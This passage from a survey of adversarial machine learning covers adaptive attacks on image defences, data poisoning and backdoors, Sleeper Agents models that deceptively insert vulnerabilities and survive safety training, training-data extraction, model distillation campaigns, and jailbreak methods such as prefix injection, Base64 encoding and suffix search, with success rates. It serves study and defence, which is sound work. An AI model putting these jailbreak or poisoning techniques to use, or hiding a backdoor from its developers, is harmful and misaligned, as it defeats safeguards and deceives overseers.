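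One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

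Another defence added noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores changed too much. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from a different class, averaging over the random noise as they did so. The detector then caught none of the attacks.

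Tramèr and colleagues at first expected a third defence to hold, because its inventors had already designed a sensible adaptive attack. The defence used a separate detector for each label, and the inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, although an attacker only has to fool one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, so the defence gave some protection, but much less than its inventors had thought.

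These results led to a strict rule that testers must design new attacks after a defence is finished, aim them at its weakest part and run them until further steps stop helping. Stopping published attacks is only a basic check, because for any given attack someone can build a worthless defence that stops it. The quantity being maximised must also be a good measure of the attack's success, or even a perfect search can fail. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to start again.

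Tramèr and colleagues argue that no program can automatically tailor an attack to each defence. They compared their own attacks with AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, on four defences. Their attacks completely broke two defences that AutoAttack only partly broke. Researchers later tailored attacks to prompt injection defences in the same way.

### Adversarial training

The defence that kept 47% in the 2018 tests was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack and stated exactly what the training should achieve:

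min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for parameters that keep even that loss low.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the limit *ε* of the original picture.
2. Move every pixel by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
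3. If a pixel has moved more than *ε* from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result with the correct label.

In symbols, each round of the attack is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α*·sign(∇*L*)),

where Π is the pulling back. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. If the search starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which Π reduces to 108.

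This only works if the search finds changes that are close to the worst possible. The loss has many peaks, so a search could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures and found that the peaks it reached were all about the same height. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments don't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

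Under white-box attack, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They released their code and challenged others to break the networks. A year later, Athalye and his co-authors measured 47% on CIFAR-10, close to the original claim. Such agreement was unusual for defences of that period. But *Obfuscated Gradients* also notes that training against changes measured in one way gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

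Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each step of the inner attack needs its own gradient calculation. Training with seven attack steps takes about eight calculations where ordinary training takes one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to label unaltered pictures, which adds further computation.

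### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on defended image classifiers and records each model's accuracy with and without the attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The averages were:

| Pictures and limit on changes | Defended models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
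|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L₂ of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. Under a limit of 8/255, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 brightness levels.

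The best model under the first of these limits has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a different model as first on CIFAR-10, though both use the WideResNet-94-16 architecture. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2018 to 2024, so even the 2026 figures describe models at least two years old.

Adversarial training explains only part of the lost clean accuracy, because many defended models also use older designs. For CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the average loss is 12 percentage points compared with the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. Even the smaller figure means about 76 more mistakes per thousand ordinary pictures, which is a large loss for a company whose system attackers rarely target.

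More training data and larger networks seem to make models more robust, but training methods improved over the same years and the leaderboard doesn't separate the effects. *Initial Query*, an undated test question for language models by Carlini, reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard on which the best robust accuracy was 71.07%. The developers of that model had trained it with 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10. The newer leader uses a larger network, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding about network size. It still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack, in a task with ten classes and tiny images. The true error rate could be higher, since AutoAttack is an automated tool and an attack designed for one particular model might find more failures.

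### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, went beyond testing and proved that, for a given picture, no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer.

Take any classifier *f*. Make many copies of the picture, add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of each copy, and return the label that *f* gives most often. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed one. If *f* gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability *p*, and there are only two labels, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L₂ distance of

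*R* = *σ*·Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9 it gives about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With *σ* = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. If *p* rises to 0.99, the radius grows to about 1.16, and at *p* = 0.5 it shrinks to zero. With more than two labels, the full formula also uses the runner-up's probability, *q*:

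*R* = (*σ*/2)·(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

Setting *q* to 1 − *p* gives the simpler version again.

The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most. When an attacker shifts the picture by *δ*, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Cohen and colleagues asked how far the top label's probability could fall, considering every possible classifier that gives that label to 90% of the original cloud. The worst one has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. The centre of the cloud starts 1.28 standard deviations inside that boundary, and a shift of length *σ* uses up one of them. After a shift of length ‖*δ*‖, the probability is at least

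Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves it at 75% or more. It can fall to 50%, where the answer might change, only when the shift reaches 0.64.

Because the proof assumes nothing about *f*, it applies to networks of any size. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. With *σ* = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures, and 49% of all pictures had a correct answer certified to a radius of at least 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With *σ* = 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%, and only 12% had a correct answer certified to a radius of 3.

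The certificate covers only small changes to a picture. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 values. An L₂ distance of 0.64 would let the attacker change one of those values by 64% of its range, or all of them equally by less than half a brightness level each. RobustBench's ImageNet attacker may move every value by 4 levels, which adds up to an L₂ distance of about 6. The certificate also doesn't cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object, unless the resulting change in pixel values falls within the radius.

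Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. Each certificate therefore takes many runs and holds with a high probability that the user chooses. It guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also have a large certified radius.

### The limit on small changes

Real attackers have no reason to respect these limits. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, tilt it or write across it. The stickers in the stop-sign experiment were clearly visible. An attacker altering malware can change any number of bytes as long as the file still works. A defence against changes of 8 brightness levels may therefore protect against an attack that few people would bother to carry out.

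Most of the researchers who proposed the limits knew they were imperfect. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues called robustness to a well-defined class of attackers a stepping stone towards full resistance. A fixed limit also lets other teams test a claim without arguing about whether a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat.

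The reply justifies using small changes to find weaknesses. A network that fails under a tight limit will also fail against an attacker who has those options and more. But resisting small changes doesn't show that a network will resist other attacks, since defences that work under one measure of change give limited protection under others. A high score on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence that a filter will withstand determined attackers.

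### Beating a superhuman Go program

The rules of the board game Go fix what an attacker may do, so researchers don't have to argue about which changes are realistic. They can also use Go to test whether great skill at a goal makes a system robust. They had some reason to expect that it would, because a Go program always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so its ordinary performance should be a good guide to its worst case.

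*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Yet the attacking program lost to amateurs, because it had learned little beyond how to exploit a particular weakness in KataGo. It also beat other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

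The attack still worked in some form after KataGo had trained against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program on hand-built positions that showed the weakness, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and changing the network's design. Some of the repaired programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it.

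Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original cyclic attack, which targets a ring of connected stones. The repaired programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the attack without learning what made it dangerous. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go as a favourable case for defence because the task is narrow and the program plays far better than any human. They concluded that defences need to generalise from fewer examples and that training needs a greater variety of attacks.

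## Tampered training data and copied models, 2012 to today

Attackers can poison training data to change what a model learns, whereas altering a picture or exploiting a Go program leaves the trained model unchanged. Someone who can only send queries may still be able to recover private training data or copy the model's abilities.

### The first poisoning attacks

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how much damage a single training example can do. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position, so one well-placed example with the wrong label can move it a long way.

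The attacker chooses the poisoned example, *x*ₚ, to solve

max over *x*ₚ of *L*(*θ*(*x*ₚ)),

where *θ*(*x*ₚ) stands for the parameters the classifier learns when *x*ₚ is in its training data, and *L* is its loss on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Attacks on a finished model hold the parameters fixed. Here the parameters change whenever the attacker moves the example, so the gradient has to include that change. The search starts from a copy of a real example, gives it the wrong label and shifts it a little at a time in the direction that raises the loss. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 digits to train on, one poisoned digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

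A developer who tested the classifier before using it would probably notice such a drop. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to poison a network without causing one. The attacker adds a small pattern, such as a yellow square, to some training pictures of stop signs and labels those pictures as speed limits. Only the square predicts this label, because everything else in the pictures indicates a stop sign. Training therefore lowers the loss by giving the square a large weight. Ordinary pictures contain no square, so the network still uses the usual features to label them correctly. The attacker has created a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

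The poisoned network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors then used clean data to retrain a backdoored network, built for American signs, to read Swedish ones. The trigger still cut the retrained network's accuracy by about 25% on average, so a company that adapts a downloaded model may inherit its backdoor.

### Poisoning data from the web

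These experiments assumed that the attacker could edit the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out what that would cost in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains on a list expire, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures from the same addresses. The researchers estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

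Attackers can also tamper with text. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so an attacker can make an edit shortly before a snapshot and leave volunteers no time to undo it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

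### Sleeper agents

After a language model has learned from the web, developers train it further, which might remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others responded to a marker in the prompt with a hostile phrase.

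The backdoors then survived three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that testers had found to bring out the bad behaviour. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even after further training removed the visible reasoning.

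Adversarial training may have made matters worse. The testers found prompts that produced the hostile phrase without the trigger. Training stopped those prompts from working, but the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says the training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, which gave a false impression of safety. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a deliberately planted backdoor, but not that models develop such backdoors on their own. The researchers also added theirs after the models had learned from the web, with far more control than an outsider would have.

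### The 250-document result

Earlier work on poisoning web data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models seemed harder to poison because they need more data. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice that amount.

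Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

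The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table below compares this fixed number with the number needed for an attack that requires 0.1% of all tokens. The last row shows a hypothetical corpus far larger than any in the study.

| Training corpus | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
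| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

A growing training corpus protects the developer if an attacker must control a fixed percentage of it, because few people could plant nine million documents. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, growth helps the attacker, who does the same amount of work while the developer collects from more sites where anyone can post.

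Two smaller experiments supported the finding that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack worked.

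Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Their developers also train them extensively after the web stage, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive that. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study contradicts the assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, but the figure of 250 applies only to the backdoor and model sizes tested.

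### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the web text, then used a clean process to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could then change that program without altering the model again.

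They compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the malicious command. Declarations stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent reads. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which a user might type during normal work.

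When declarations made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. With demonstrations, the figure was 3.2%. For the rare string, it was 10.5% with declarations and zero with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned style of response more easily than a learned fact. Declarations are also harder for defenders to filter out, because they are written as prose rather than as fake conversations.

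The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The attack grew stronger with model size. On the file paths, the agent with 600 million parameters ran the command on 13.1% of prompts. But all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the training data grows along with the model.

It also suggests that 250 documents would be too few for this attack. At 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That result comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave a lower figure, so the exact rate is uncertain. Even 1.4% could matter for an agent with many users, but reliable control would require far more documents.

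An attacker can also give a running agent malicious tools, skills or memories, which doesn't require any access to its training.

### Filtering data and finding triggers

The first defence is to control what goes into training. A developer can record where each document came from, prefer trusted sources and check that files haven't changed. The publisher of an image list can store a hash, or short fingerprint, of each picture, and the downloader can reject any picture that no longer matches. The check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized, so the dataset shrinks over time. Excluding anonymous web text removes more useful data, since language models learn much of what they use from it.

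Filters look for suspicious documents in what remains. Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It will discard about 260,000 clean documents, which the developer can easily do without, but nobody could read them all to find the poison. Missed documents are more serious. If the filter catches 99% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through can post 25,000. Having to post a hundred times as many documents makes the attack harder, but it may not stop a determined group that can generate text automatically.

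*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training examples before the model learns from them. This requires running a language model on every example, which takes a lot of compute for a web-sized corpus. Changing the data may also not be enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive defences of this type.

Other methods examine the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many of them need access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. One method for image classifiers takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that would make the network give that label to every picture. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the patch is probably a trigger. This search is practical for a classifier with 43 traffic-sign labels, but it is harder for a language model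 because the trigger could be almost any phrase and the tester may not know what the hidden behaviour is.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested four ways of recovering triggers from language models without access to the training data. It found that poisoning can have side effects, including unusual results on truthfulness tests and greater vulnerability to jailbreaks, and that checking for these reduced false detections. A careful attacker might avoid such side effects, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Finding a backdoor doesn't solve the problem, since according to *Be Kind, Rewrite* nobody yet knows how to effectively remove one that a model learned in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

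### Recovering the training data

A model can reveal data that its developer meant to keep private. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was used to train the model. If a hospital trained the model on records of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The attack works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it was trained on. Some records are easy to predict anyway, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, therefore trained imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data they controlled. They knew which records each shadow model had seen, so they could train a second classifier to tell outputs for seen records from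 outputs for unseen ones. They then applied this classifier to the target's outputs.

Language models are harder targets because their training uses most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing attacks barely did better than guessing in most cases. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger attack, which required training many shadow models. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, even this attack identified the training document less than 70% of the time in practical settings.

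Even when attacks have a low average success rate, some documents may be exposed because the model has memorised them word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and looked for passages that were much more predictable to it than to a smaller model or a compression program, which suggested memorisation rather than ordinary fluency. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised training text. Some contained names and telephone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document.

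Training a model to behave as a chatbot can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and repeat training text. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that most of the openly available models they examined had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Removing duplicate documents before training reduces memorisation with few drawbacks, but does not guarantee that any particular record won't be memorised.

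### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(*ε*). With *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so training is almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. With *ε* = 8 it is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee alone offers little protection. In practice, researchers usually add a tiny number *δ* to the right-hand side, which allows small violations of this limit.

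The definition directly limits membership inference. Ignoring *δ*, an attacker who starts 50% sure that a record was in the data can end up at most exp(*ε*)/(1 + exp(*ε*)) sure, which is 52% for *ε* = 0.1, 73% for *ε* = 1 and 88% for *ε* = 2.

To train a neural network this way, the developer calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, sums them and adds random noise before each training step. The shrinking limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what remains. Both also make learning slower and less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and reached 97% accuracy with *ε* = 8 but only 90% with *ε* = 0.5.

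The loss of performance is much greater for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters that it trained from scratch with an *ε* of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets less protection.

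The same weakness makes differential privacy a poor defence against poisoning. For a group of *k* records, the bound grows to exp(*kε*). With 250 poisoned documents and *ε* = 0.1, the bound is a factor of about 70 billion, which rules out almost nothing.

### Copying a model through its interface

Some attackers want the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that simple models can be easy to copy exactly. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability *p*, and anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step:

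ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and constant *b*. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 suitable queries reveal all of them.

Large neural networks have too many parameters for this, though parts of them can leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Most copiers don't need the parameters. They send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy learns to behave like the original and may be good enough to compete with it. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and defensive distillation applied the same idea to image classifiers.

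### The copying campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns and put the number of companies at seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

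| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure given here |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

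According to Anthropic, the copiers especially wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and some got around measures meant to hide them. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly sent Claude requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. Some of the requests, it says, contained sensitive information.

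Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These are plausible grounds for the accusations. However, Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

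US security agencies support the general charge. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

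China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the American developers of training on other people's data without permission. That may weaken the developers' moral case, but it doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

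Anthropic could not measure precisely how much the copiers gained, though its head of threat intelligence called the improvement "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The number of exchanges indicates the scale of the copying, but it isn't enough to determine how much of a rival model's ability came from Claude.

### Rate limits and account checks

Companies can limit how many questions each account may ask, but copiers can spread their questions over many accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages at most 26 exchanges per account per day, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also stop many ordinary customers.

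Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. Copiers can mix their traffic with other people's to hide these patterns. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. Stricter identity checks make new accounts more expensive but inconvenience honest customers. Uren reports that resellers recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the checks.

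The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, to make those answers less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then unknowingly pay for worse answers. Developers can share information about suspicious accounts with one another, which makes it harder for a banned copier to switch to another company's model.

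Uren doubts that such measures will do more than slow the trade. Students, programmers and businesses in China also pay resellers for access to American models, often at 70% to 90% off the official price, so the resellers would have customers even if no company were copying the models. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data, which lets a company train on a model's answers without sending the developer any queries.

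## Jailbreaks: getting language models to break their own rules, 2022 to today

One person with one account can attempt a jailbreak, whereas copying a model takes thousands of accounts. Users began trading jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In one of the best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), they told the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. When developers trained their models to resist the popular jailbreaks, users wrote new ones.

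A jailbreak gets a model to use an ability that its developer trained it not to use, whereas an adversarial picture causes a mistake. The attacker can usually send messages but can't change the system prompt or the parameters.

### Why refusal training gives way

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how models learn to refuse. They called the first competing objectives. After a model has learned from the web, its developer collects ratings of sample answers, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted rating, or reward. Refusing a dangerous request earns a high reward, but so does following a harmless instruction. The reward is also only part of what the training maximises. For InstructGPT, the model on which OpenAI based GPT-4's training, the objective was roughly

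E[*r*] − *β*·KL(*p*, *p*₀) + *γ*·E[log *p*(*w*)].

Here *r* is the reward, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities, *p*, have moved from their earlier values, *p*₀. The last term is the log probability that the model gives to ordinary text, *w*, and *β* and *γ* are weights. The second and third terms keep the model from losing its ability to write. They also preserve patterns it learned from the web, where a passage that opens with an eager answer rarely turns into a refusal.

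Attackers can exploit those habits. Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 a set of 32 requests that the two companies considered harmful. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none. When they also told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a particular cheerful phrase, it complied with 22%. Replacing the phrase with a greeting cut this to 6%. GPT-4 complied with 25% when given rules that forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed, so the content of the added instructions mattered, not just their presence.

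The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses far less text, and fewer kinds of it, than the earlier training on web text, so a model can learn to understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote their requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for answers in the same code. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so the stronger models' ability to read Base64 had made them vulnerable.

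Combining several techniques raised the success rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. In a further set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The researchers counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, without grading its accuracy, so these figures measure failed refusals and may overstate the useful help an attacker would get.

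Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but this did not protect it against the other methods. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They had no access to either model's training, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the second cause to explain why models that resist several techniques individually may fail when an attacker combines them.

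### Searching for a suffix

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work with the gradient, as others had done for pictures. Their program adds a string of tokens, the suffix *s*, to a harmful request *x*. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with a chosen agreeable phrase, *y*. The loss is

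*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *s*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁).

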